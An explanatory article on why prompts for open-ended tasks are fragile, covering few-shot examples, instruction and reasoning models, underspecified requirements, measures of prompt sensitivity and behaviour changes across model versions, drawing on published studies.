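# Why prompts for tasks that cannot be fully specified are fragile, and how examples in a prompt can overfit a language model

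## How a prompt tells a language model what to do

A prompt is all the text that a person or program gives a large language model before it answers, including the instructions, any worked examples and the input to work on. The same model can translate a letter or plan a holiday, and the prompt determines which. Prompt engineering is the craft of writing prompts that reliably produce the wanted result, which is hard for open-ended tasks. Prompts for these tasks are often fragile, meaning that small changes in the wording, the input or the model version change the results markedly. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Prompt engineering* that even two releases within one model family can produce different results, and it recommends tying a finished product to one fixed release. Worked examples in the prompt can make the results steadier, but the model may also reproduce features of the examples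 that their author never meant as part of the task.

### The prompt as a condition

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The software may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can give different answers.

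The probability of a whole answer, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Everything to its right is the condition, the text already in place when the model computes the next probability. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and they stay fixed while people use it. So the only thing that turns a translator into a holiday planner is the text to the right of the bar. That text has up to three parts:

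p(output | instructions, examples, input)

An instruction states in ordinary language what the output should be. An example pairs an input with its desired output, and researchers also call it a demonstration, an exemplar or a shot. The input is the new case the prompt's author wants the model to handle.

The older way to fit a model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the name in-context learning to the alternative, in which a model adapts to a task from the text of the prompt alone. The paper distinguished zero-shot prompting, which uses an instruction and no examples, from one-shot prompting, which adds one example, and few-shot prompting, which adds several. "Learning" is a loose word here, since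 nothing remains in the model once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues also meant the terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

### One task, two prompts

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer emails by urgency. A zero-shot prompt for the job could be:

```
Sort the customer email below by urgency.
Answer with one word: high, medium or low.

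Email: You charged me twice for my March order. Please
refund one of the payments.
Urgency:
```

A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and puts some emails with their labels before the new one:

```
Sort each customer email by urgency.
Answer with one word: high, medium or low.

Email: Your website is down and we cannot place our order.
Urgency: high

Email: Could you tell me when the new catalogue comes out?
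Urgency: low

Email: My parcel arrived today, but one of the cups is broken.
Urgency: medium

Email: You charged me twice for my March order. Please
refund one of the payments.
Urgency:
```

In both cases the model computes a distribution over what follows the last "Urgency:". With made-up numbers, the zero-shot prompt might give "medium" a probability of 0.55, "high" 0.25 and "low" 0.10, leaving 0.10 for everything else, such as an apology to the customer. Adding examples makes everything else less likely, because every earlier "Urgency:" is followed by a single word. The examples also shift probability among the three labels. A broken cup rated "medium" a few lines above may make the model more likely to rate a double charge "medium" too, and that label might rise to 0.75. Brown and colleagues scored multiple-choice tasks on the same principle, by comparing the probabilities their model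 gave to the permitted answers.

### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They ran it on more than two dozen sets of language tasks in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot form. Each few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit in the model's 2,048-token limit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The few-shot score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also answered from memory. Across tasks, the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting often grew with the size of the model.

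Brown and colleagues' test of GPT-3 on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, shows what examples can add to a prompt. A plain language model cannot tell that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so it gives some probability to longer, equally plausible continuations. When the task was recast as a series of filled-in blanks, each followed by its missing word, GPT-3 reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% zero-shot. With only one example in the new format, it scored 72.5%, lower than with none. The zero-shot runs used a different layout, so the ten-point gain reflects both the layout and the examples.

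Few-shot prompting spread quickly from there, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) already treated it as the standard method to improve on in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It did poorly on problems that take several steps. In one of their examples, a man has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. A standard few-shot prompt shows only the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues wrote out the steps before the answer: two cans of three make six, and five plus six is 11. They called such a series of intermediate steps a chain of thought. The prompt then continued with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. After the standard example, the model answered 27. After the example with the steps, it wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9. With eight such examples, the largest models more than doubled their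 score on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, while small models gained nothing.

The product formula above helps explain the gain. Each step, once written, joins the text to the right of the bar, so the final answer is conditioned on it. Steps that come after the answer cannot influence it, and when Wei and colleagues had the model give its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with standard prompting. Having the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning did not help either, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and that extra computation alone was not enough.

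### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

GPT-3 depended so much on examples because it was a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A base model treats an instruction as the opening of a document, and documents that open with an instruction continue in many ways. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, says that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. He explains that the model guesses at the pattern of the text as if it were on a random web page. Likewise, if the zero-shot email prompt lacked its closing "Urgency:", a base model could well add another sentence to the customer's complaint. After three emails with labels, the pattern is obvious, and the most probable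 continuation is the one the author wants.

Instruction tuning removes much of this need by training the model further. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used their work in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
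2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs of the model for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The researchers adjusted the weights of the first model by reinforcement learning, so that it produced outputs that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference does not only reflect the taste of the people who trained it.

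OpenAI made the tuned models the default for its customers in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. In terms of the formula, tuning changes the weights so that, given only an instruction, most of the probability is on texts that carry it out. An author no longer needs examples to signal that the text is a task. Examples still show what a good output looks like, and instruction-tuned models respond to them too, since some of the training prompts that the contractors wrote for Ouyang and colleagues were few-shot prompts.

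A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. They gave a base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic with checkable answers, along with a short template that told it to reason before answering. The model attempted each problem 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and reinforcement learning made the more successful attempts more probable. The researchers rewarded the model for keeping to the format but put no other constraint on its reasoning, and they gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate. During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew steadily longer. To get a more readable model, the researchers then repeated the process with additional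 stages, which included thousands of samples of readable reasoning.

DeepSeek's researchers contrast this with two ways of getting a chain of thought by prompting: carefully designed few-shot examples, or a bare sentence such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model needs neither, since it writes the steps anyway. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its reasoning models to avoid that sentence. OpenAI also changed its advice on examples. In *OpenAI reasoning models*, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its documentation for o1 and o3, two early reasoning models. OpenAI advises users to try a prompt without examples first, and to add a few if the requirements for the output are complex. The examples should agree closely with the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. Willison was surprised by the advice to start without examples,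 since giving examples was still the most powerful prompting tip he knew. In *Reasoning models*, OpenAI recommends stating a clear goal, firm constraints and the form of the output, without prescribing every intermediate step.

By late 2026 the strongest models combine both kinds of training. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These models follow plain instructions far better than GPT-3 did. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI rates Astra above its own earlier models at following instructions, and says that it fills routine gaps from context and asks the user when the answer could change the outcome. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

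### What the email prompts leave open

Neither email prompt defines urgency, which could depend on how upset the customer is, how much money the shop stands to lose, or how soon the problem will get worse. An angry letter about a late catalogue is urgent only by the first measure, so "high" and "low" ratings both fit the instruction. Brown and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. The request doesn't specify the format or what to include, and they doubted that even careful clarification would always convey exactly what the author wants. A model still returns an answer, so something other than the prompt decides these points, and it may decide them differently if the wording or the model changes.

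The few-shot prompt specifies a little more, since it shows three judgements. But the only email rated "low" also happens to be the only question, and a model that picked up this pattern might give the same rating to "Could you stop the payment that leaves my account tonight?" Anthropic advises authors to vary their examples enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns, but three emails can contain many of them. Prompts of this kind therefore raise the questions of what determines the model's behaviour in cases the prompt does not cover, and what the model picks up from the examples besides the rule their author intended.

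## What it means that a task cannot be fully specified

The shop's email prompt leaves "urgency" undefined, a gap that researchers call underspecification. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define it as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A requirement is one checkable thing the prompt's author wants from an output, such as a mention of visa rules for trips abroad.

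The main example in this study, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a prompt for a trip adviser. It tells the model to recommend destinations, places to stay, activities and restaurants that suit the user's budget, dates and interests. It also tells the model to be friendly, casual and enthusiastic, to clarify vague preferences and not to handle bookings. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. A model can follow every instruction by cheerfully suggesting Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. But the prompt contains nothing about weather or visas, so the itinerary may or may not warn of them, and a traveller who relies on it could book outdoor activities in bad weather or be refused entry at the border.

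Suppose the prompt's author wants three things that the prompt leaves out: a weather warning, a note on visas and a follow-up question to the user. An answer can include or omit each one, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of answer comply with the same prompt. With n unstated requirements there are up to 2ⁿ. Yang and colleagues drew up 20 plausible requirements for the trip adviser. Nine restate lines of the prompt, and the other eleven go beyond it, covering things such as age-appropriate activities, seasonal transport and park rules. Eleven unstated requirements allow up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and each requirement the author adds to the prompt halves that number. For any single request the number is usually smaller, since a rule about age makes no difference if the user hasn't mentioned age, and some requirements exclude others.

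Whether a requirement is essential depends on who is using the prompt. Yang and colleagues had three people mark the important requirements for each task and kept every item that at least one of them chose, because people who build the same product can have different priorities. So the text of a prompt isn't enough to tell whether it is underspecified. The trip-adviser prompt may be good enough for someone planning one holiday, who can ask again if the first answer disappoints, but inadequate for a company that uses it to answer thousands of strangers.

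### Neighbouring problems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity, where a sentence has more than one meaning, from mere lack of detail. Its example of the latter is "I am going to visit one of my sisters", which has one meaning but leaves open which sister. The trip-adviser prompt also lacks detail, although each line is clear enough. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, also set aside clear tasks with ambiguous inputs. For example, asking a model whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" is a clear task, although the sentence does not settle the answer.

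*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) formalizes the distinction between ambiguity and underspecification for reasoning problems, which a solver translates into variables and constraints before solving for a target variable. A problem is ambiguous if several translations are possible, and underspecified if the translation is fixed but the target can't be computed from it. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the number left is y = x₀ − 1, but the problem doesn't give x₀. This notion of underspecification is narrower than that of Yang and colleagues, because a model can't justify any answer without x₀, whereas the trip-adviser prompt permits too many answers.

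An underspecified task is also different from a hard one. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers by hand is hard, but the answer is fixed and a more able solver will find it, whereas no amount of ability will recover the number of Janet's eggs. Li and colleagues tested whether models could choose the right question to ask when a problem was missing one fact. The models chose correctly more than 80% of the time in school mathematics but less than 50% of the time in logic and planning, and they had trouble even with problems they could solve when no fact was missing.

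Rewording a prompt can help when the model fails to pick up a badly worded requirement, but it cannot supply a requirement that was never written down, such as a visa rule. Experiments easily confuse these two faults. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies of sensitivity to wording used prompts with no instruction and no list of permitted labels. They wrote ten variants of such bare prompts and ten with clear instructions and labels, and ran them on ten models. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the bare variants and by 2–3% across the others. On some classification tasks, however, the clear instructions gave lower accuracy or even more variation, mostly with base models. Missing instructions and labels therefore explain much of the reported sensitivity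 to wording, but not all of it.

The word "underspecified" also has an older use in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. They showed in medical imaging, language processing and other fields that models differing only in the random seed of their training can behave differently once people use them. In their case the training data and test score don't fully determine the model, whereas an underspecified prompt doesn't fully determine the output of a model that is already fixed. The two problems are connected because the way a model fills a gap in a prompt depends on which of the possible models the training happened to produce.

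### Why some tasks resist full specification

Writing a longer list rarely closes the gaps in a prompt, for the same reasons that contracts between people are rarely complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties surely did not mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. People cannot foresee every circumstance, trying to takes effort, and some conditions are hard to describe without ambiguity. The paper applies this point to reward functions, the numerical objectives used to train AI systems, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models.

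Many requirements apply only under certain conditions. The visa rule matters only for trips abroad, so an author who tests the prompt on domestic holidays won't notice if it is missing. Other requirements, like a ban on suggesting dangerous activities, concern failures that are rare but serious. Of the 60 requirements that Yang and colleagues collected for three tasks, 40% were conditional, compared with 14.3% of those they extracted from existing prompts.

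Requirements can also conflict. The list for product descriptions requires text that is easy to skim but forbids Markdown, the markup used for headings and bullet points. Unless the author ranks the two, the model determines which one takes priority. A list of 20 requirements contains 190 pairs, and although most don't conflict, the author has to find the ones that do.

Even long documents by specialists have this problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, with requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. Where five OpenAI models disagreed most about how to respond,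 all five broke the spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The researchers traced such cases to contradictions and unclear principles in the document. The three models that judged compliance also interpreted the spec differently, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

Other standards are tacit, and the person who holds them may not notice that the written version leaves them out. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners wrote criteria for judging the outputs of a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. All nine wanted no hashtags in the results. One meant that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the # sign. An automatic check for the # character satisfied only the second.

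The same study found that people's criteria can change as they grade outputs. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

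Criteria drift is a deeper obstacle than rare conditions or conflicts, which a patient enough author could find in advance. With drift, the requirement does not yet exist when the author writes the prompt. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because their participants adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce new outputs. Their study, with nine people in sessions of up to 40 minutes, is too small and short to prove this, but standards also change over longer periods. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two rounds, and the researchers had to correct for shifts in each person's rating of a control idea before they could tell whether the AI's ideas had improved.

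### From gaps to fragility

The argument that prompts for open-ended tasks are fragile starts from these gaps:

1. The list of requirements is open, so any prompt leaves some of them out.
2. The model fills the gaps from its default behaviour, which is what it does about a requirement that the prompt does not mention.
3. Default behaviour varies with the model and with the wording of the prompt.
4. Therefore the results vary when the model or the wording changes, even if the author's wishes have stayed the same.

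An open list does no harm if every competent reader would complete it the same way. Someone who orders filet mignon in a restaurant expects it to be cooked without having to say so, while someone who uses the same words at a butcher's expects raw meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to illustrate lack of detail, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about contracts, where custom and law supply the terms that nobody wrote down. The first premise therefore matters only for omissions that leave more than one acceptable reading, as the definition by Yang and colleagues already requires.

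A model may not fill a gap in a task the way people would. Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models sentences such as "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio", each labelled X or Y, with an instruction that left out which feature decided the label. The two labelled examples were consistent with either a proper name or a negation. When the feature was negation, the human participants chose correctly every time, but the models of 2022 did not show the same preference for negation. Later models guess many unstated requirements correctly, though far from all.

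The second premise assumes that the model proceeds rather than stopping to ask. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was missing or vague, and some agents paused to request information. When a constraint was missing or vague, agents completed the task almost as often as with full instructions, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that agents doing online research mostly failed to notice missing information, and that when they did notice, they usually made an assumption and answered anyway. The premise is thus most likely to hold for side conditions on a task whose main aim is clear, which are also the requirements that prompt writers most easily forget.

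The third premise would fail if all models had the same defaults. Some researchers have argued that different models answer open-ended requests very similarly, and that their metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the data and did not find the two clusters. Much of the measured similarity arose because the answers responded to the same prompt, although some remained after allowing for this, and the paper leaves the wider question open. Models differ clearly when a request forces a choice between values. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve models on 300,000 requests built to do this, and found significant disagreement between at least two models on more than 220,000. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's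 models and Grok efficiency. Everyday requests probably divide models less.

However, a model may fill a gap the same way every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models write ten programs for each of a set of small Python tasks. They used existing variants of the tasks whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, all of which they count as underspecified. In 50–73% of the tasks, all ten programs behaved identically, and often they were all wrong. In one task, the program had to return the maximum of a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer under the task author's tests was the largest whole number.

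The argument concerns changes of model or wording, so this result, from ten runs of one model on one prompt, does not refute it. But it does mean that steady results are poor evidence that a prompt is complete. An underspecified prompt can also be consistently wrong, which is a different problem from fragility.

### Leaving things open on purpose

Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe parties who could write a fuller contract but prefer to wait, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a better-informed third party fill in the terms. They also cite a machine-learning method that generalised better to new data when its designers did not tell the model which setting the training data came from. A prompt's author who asks for a metaphor about time may want to be surprised, and a list of requirements would spoil the surprise. Yang and colleagues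 recommend omitting some requirements because models follow long lists of instructions less well. An author may do better to leave out whatever the model already does by default.

These reasons justify different omissions. Someone who would be happy with any of the possible metaphors has left out nothing essential, so the prompt is not underspecified in the sense defined above. Relying on a default is riskier, because the author has to know what the default is and check it again whenever the model changes. Postponing a decision works if somebody looks at the output before it has consequences. Criteria drift is therefore a reason to start with a short prompt and learn the requirements from the first outputs, but a poor reason to leave visas out of the prompt for a trip adviser that strangers already use, since a traveller may discover the omission only at the border.

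## How models fill the gaps, and why the result shifts

A model may mention visas even if the prompt leaves out the visa rule. Yang and colleagues measured how often, and how dependably, models meet requirements that the prompt omits. They tested the trip adviser and two other tasks, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task they wrote 20 prompts, each containing a one-line description and ten of the task's 20 requirements. They cycled through the list of requirements, so each requirement appeared in ten prompts and was missing from the other ten.

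The researchers also built a checker for every requirement, either a short program or a language model that followed a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

### What models guess

On average, models met a requirement 22.6 points less often when the prompt left it out, and in the worst case 93.1 points less often. Yet in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues call guessing it. The rate for o3-mini was 44.7%, about a fifth higher than for Llama, perhaps because a reasoning model can work out what a user would want before it answers. The kind of requirement made a much larger difference. This table sorts the same 60 requirements in three ways:

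| Sorted by | Kind of requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Format | 70.7% |
| | Content | 39.9% |
| | Style | 32.0% |
| Scope | Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| | Applies only under a condition | 22.9% |
| Origin | Published prompts | 65.2% |
| | A model's list of likely failures | 40.0% |
| | Faults in smaller models' outputs | 21.5% |

Models often open with a summary or avoid special characters even when nobody asks them to. Yang and colleagues think developers train these habits into models because they suit so many tasks. Models are much less likely to add a weather warning, which is useful only for some trips. Many instructions in published prompts are for things the model would have done anyway.

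Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Only five of the 60 requirements concern format. The rate in the last row is low partly because the researchers collected those requirements by looking for things that smaller models got wrong. The rate for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the checkers count a requirement as met whenever it does not apply. For example, a trip adviser that never mentions visas passes on every domestic trip. A threshold of 98% is also strict for checkers that disagree with a person about once in 23 verdicts. The gap between stated and unstated requirements is more reliable, because the same checkers measured both. When the researchers repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans, the gap was again large (83.6% against 59.5%), but models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. The share of unstated requirements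 that a model guesses therefore depends a good deal on the task.

Even if a model often meets an unstated requirement, its success may depend on what else is in the prompt. Across prompts that omitted a given requirement, the rate at which a model met it had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 8.9 points, more than twice that for prompts that stated it. Rates for some stated requirements also varied, mostly because those requirements conflicted with others. For example, models described error handling less often when the prompt also asked for an explanation that a beginner could follow. With all conflicts removed, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and still more than 7 for unstated ones. How often the trip adviser gave safety advice for solo travellers varied widely from prompt to prompt, although no other requirement conflicted with it.

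Behaviour that a prompt leaves unspecified may shift because a model's output depends on the whole prompt. A direct request for safety advice makes that advice more likely whatever surrounds it. Without the request, the probability of such advice depends on indirect cues, such as a line about park rules that makes warnings in general more likely. Any edit to the prompt can add or remove such cues, so changing one instruction may alter behaviour that the instruction does not mention.

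Leaving out detail can also help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested models on programming problems whose descriptions had been made vaguer. Several models consistently did better on 47 of the more than a thousand problems in LiveCodeBench, which suggests that some detail in the original descriptions had misled them.

### Measuring the spread across wordings

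One way to measure fragility is to reword a prompt several times without changing its meaning, score each version and compute the standard deviation of the scores. This requires correct answers to score against, which many authors don't have. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure for classification tasks that does without them. They had a language model write rewordings of a task description, 30 versions in all, and averaged the model's predictions for each input x over the 30. The result is a probability p(y|x) for each class y. With C classes, the sensitivity of the model on that input is

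S(x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C

where the sum runs over the classes. This is the entropy of the predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model sorts questions into six classes. If all 30 wordings lead to the same class, S is 0. If they split evenly between two classes, S is ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39, and if they spread evenly over all six, it is 1.

Their second measure, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that belong to the same class:

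C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

If the model labels one question "number" under 20 of the 30 wordings and "description" under the other 10, and the other question has the opposite split, their consistency is 1 − ½(⅓ + ⅓) = ⅔. High sensitivity with high consistency suggests that certain wordings cause the same mistakes throughout the class, so a better prompt may help. When sensitivity is high but consistency is low, the model behaves unpredictably even on similar inputs, and the problem may be the model itself.

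Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find a gap in a prompt. In a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity on Llama 3 70B all asked for a date, such as "When did the Hindenberg crash?" The correct class was "number", but the prompt did not mention dates. The researchers added one sentence saying that dates count as numbers. Over the ten questions and 30 wordings, correct predictions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300, and sensitivity on the Hindenburg question fell from 0.67 to 0.08. Adding the missing rule removed most of the instability on these questions, but the researchers wrote and tested it on the same ten, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

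A prompt that works well on one model can also work much worse on another. On CommitmentBank, a classification task with three labels, a simple prompt had a sensitivity of 0.018 and an average score of 0.92 on Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.203 and 0.67 on Mixtral 8x7B. Adding a description of each class lowered Mixtral's sensitivity to 0.013, but more detail does not always make results steadier. On another task, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, the same kind of description made Llama 3 more sensitive and lowered its score from 0.95 to 0.74.

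Low sensitivity does not prove that a prompt is complete, since a model that always gives the same wrong class has a sensitivity of zero. But on average, variation in outputs indicates missing requirements. In Richter and Papadakis's coding experiments, programs written from underspecified descriptions were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written from the original descriptions.

### Why bare prompts are unstable

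Pecher and colleagues' comparison of bare prompts with clear instructions also shows how a missing instruction makes scores unstable. Many of the bare prompts derive from those Brown and colleagues wrote for GPT-3 and contain little more than a text and a place for the label. Researchers often score a model by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels at that place, ignoring what the model would write.

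Pecher and colleagues found that with bare prompts, the probabilities of the label words ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, and the most probable next tokens had nothing to do with the task. Suppose that after a film review a model gives "positive" a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ and "negative" 3 × 10⁻⁹. The scorer records "negative", although the model would almost certainly have written neither word, and a trivial change to the prompt could reverse the order. Clear instructions usually made the labels much more probable. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.757. The correlation was weaker for two other Llama models, at 0.532 and 0.337.

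The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the correct label from the activity of each layer of the model. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate for bare prompts than for prompts with instructions. So bare prompts made the model worse at processing the question as well as at expressing the answer.

Putting two examples of each label in the prompt was the most consistent remedy that Pecher and colleagues tried. It raised accuracy and reduced the spread more than any other single change, and it worked best on instruction-tuned models. It did about as well as calibration, a correction to the label probabilities that requires access to the model's internals. This result fits the view that the instability came from what the prompts left out, because examples show both what the task is and which words count as answers.

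Every model did worse with clear instructions than with bare prompts on AG News, a task that sorts news items into four topics. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B did so on all three text-classification tasks. The researchers suspect that small or old models handle long instructions poorly, or that some models were trained on the test data. All their models had between 3 and 13 billion weights, so the results give little evidence of how strong the effect is in the largest models.

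Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested a wider range of models: 50 open models with up to 72 billion weights. Their main test used prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones from the same series, and instruction-tuned models were nearly always steadier than base models. Examples helped here too, and the first usually helped most. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of the network's parts, were less steady than models that use all their weights every time. The researchers suggest that a change of wording may send the text through different parts.

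They also examined how words combine to produce an answer. The interaction between two words is the effect they have together beyond their separate effects:

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Here v is a score for how strongly the model favours the correct answer when the researchers hide the other words. Interactions among larger sets of words can be measured in the same way. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt switched the model from the correct answer to a wrong one. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed markedly. The method works from the model's outputs on partly hidden questions, so it describes the model's behaviour, not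 its internal mechanism. The results do suggest that a model can keep giving the same answer while the influences behind it change.

### When the model changes

Fragility can also appear when nobody has touched the prompt. Researchers then run the same prompt on two versions of a model and look for regressions, meaning inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. With y as the correct answer, a regression is an input x for which

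M_old(x) = y and M_new(x) ≠ y

Without correct answers, an author can still count how often the outcome changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, defines this drift as the probability that versions t and t + 1 choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

The outcome g might be to answer, to refuse or to pass the request to a person. Drift above zero may be an improvement, so it only identifies requests that somebody should inspect. It also doesn't measure changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, for example if the trip adviser still answers but stops mentioning visas.

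In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues looked for regressions in individual requirements by running their prompts on three 2024 releases of GPT-4o and three successive versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Most updates raised a requirement's success rate or changed it by no more than a point, but in 22.9% of cases the rate fell. It fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt omitted, almost twice the share for stated ones. On the health and lesson-planning tasks, the shares were 4.3% for omitted requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

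One of the worst cases followed a minor update. Between the May and August releases of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A shop that relied on the old default would have published worse descriptions without changing its prompt. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that developers train each new version to follow instructions better, which preserves the behavior a prompt asks for, while the defaults can change.

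Such a change is easy to miss by reading a few outputs. Suppose a requirement matters for a share r of inputs, the model violates it in a share v of those, and a reader notices a violation with probability n. The number of outputs N that the reader must inspect to have a 95% chance of noticing the problem is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × n)

If a visa rule matters for one trip in five, the model breaks it on half of those trips, and the reader never overlooks a violation, then N is 29. The reader would have to repeat the work after each change to the prompt or the model. An author who does not have visas in mind will probably overlook some violations, which raises N.

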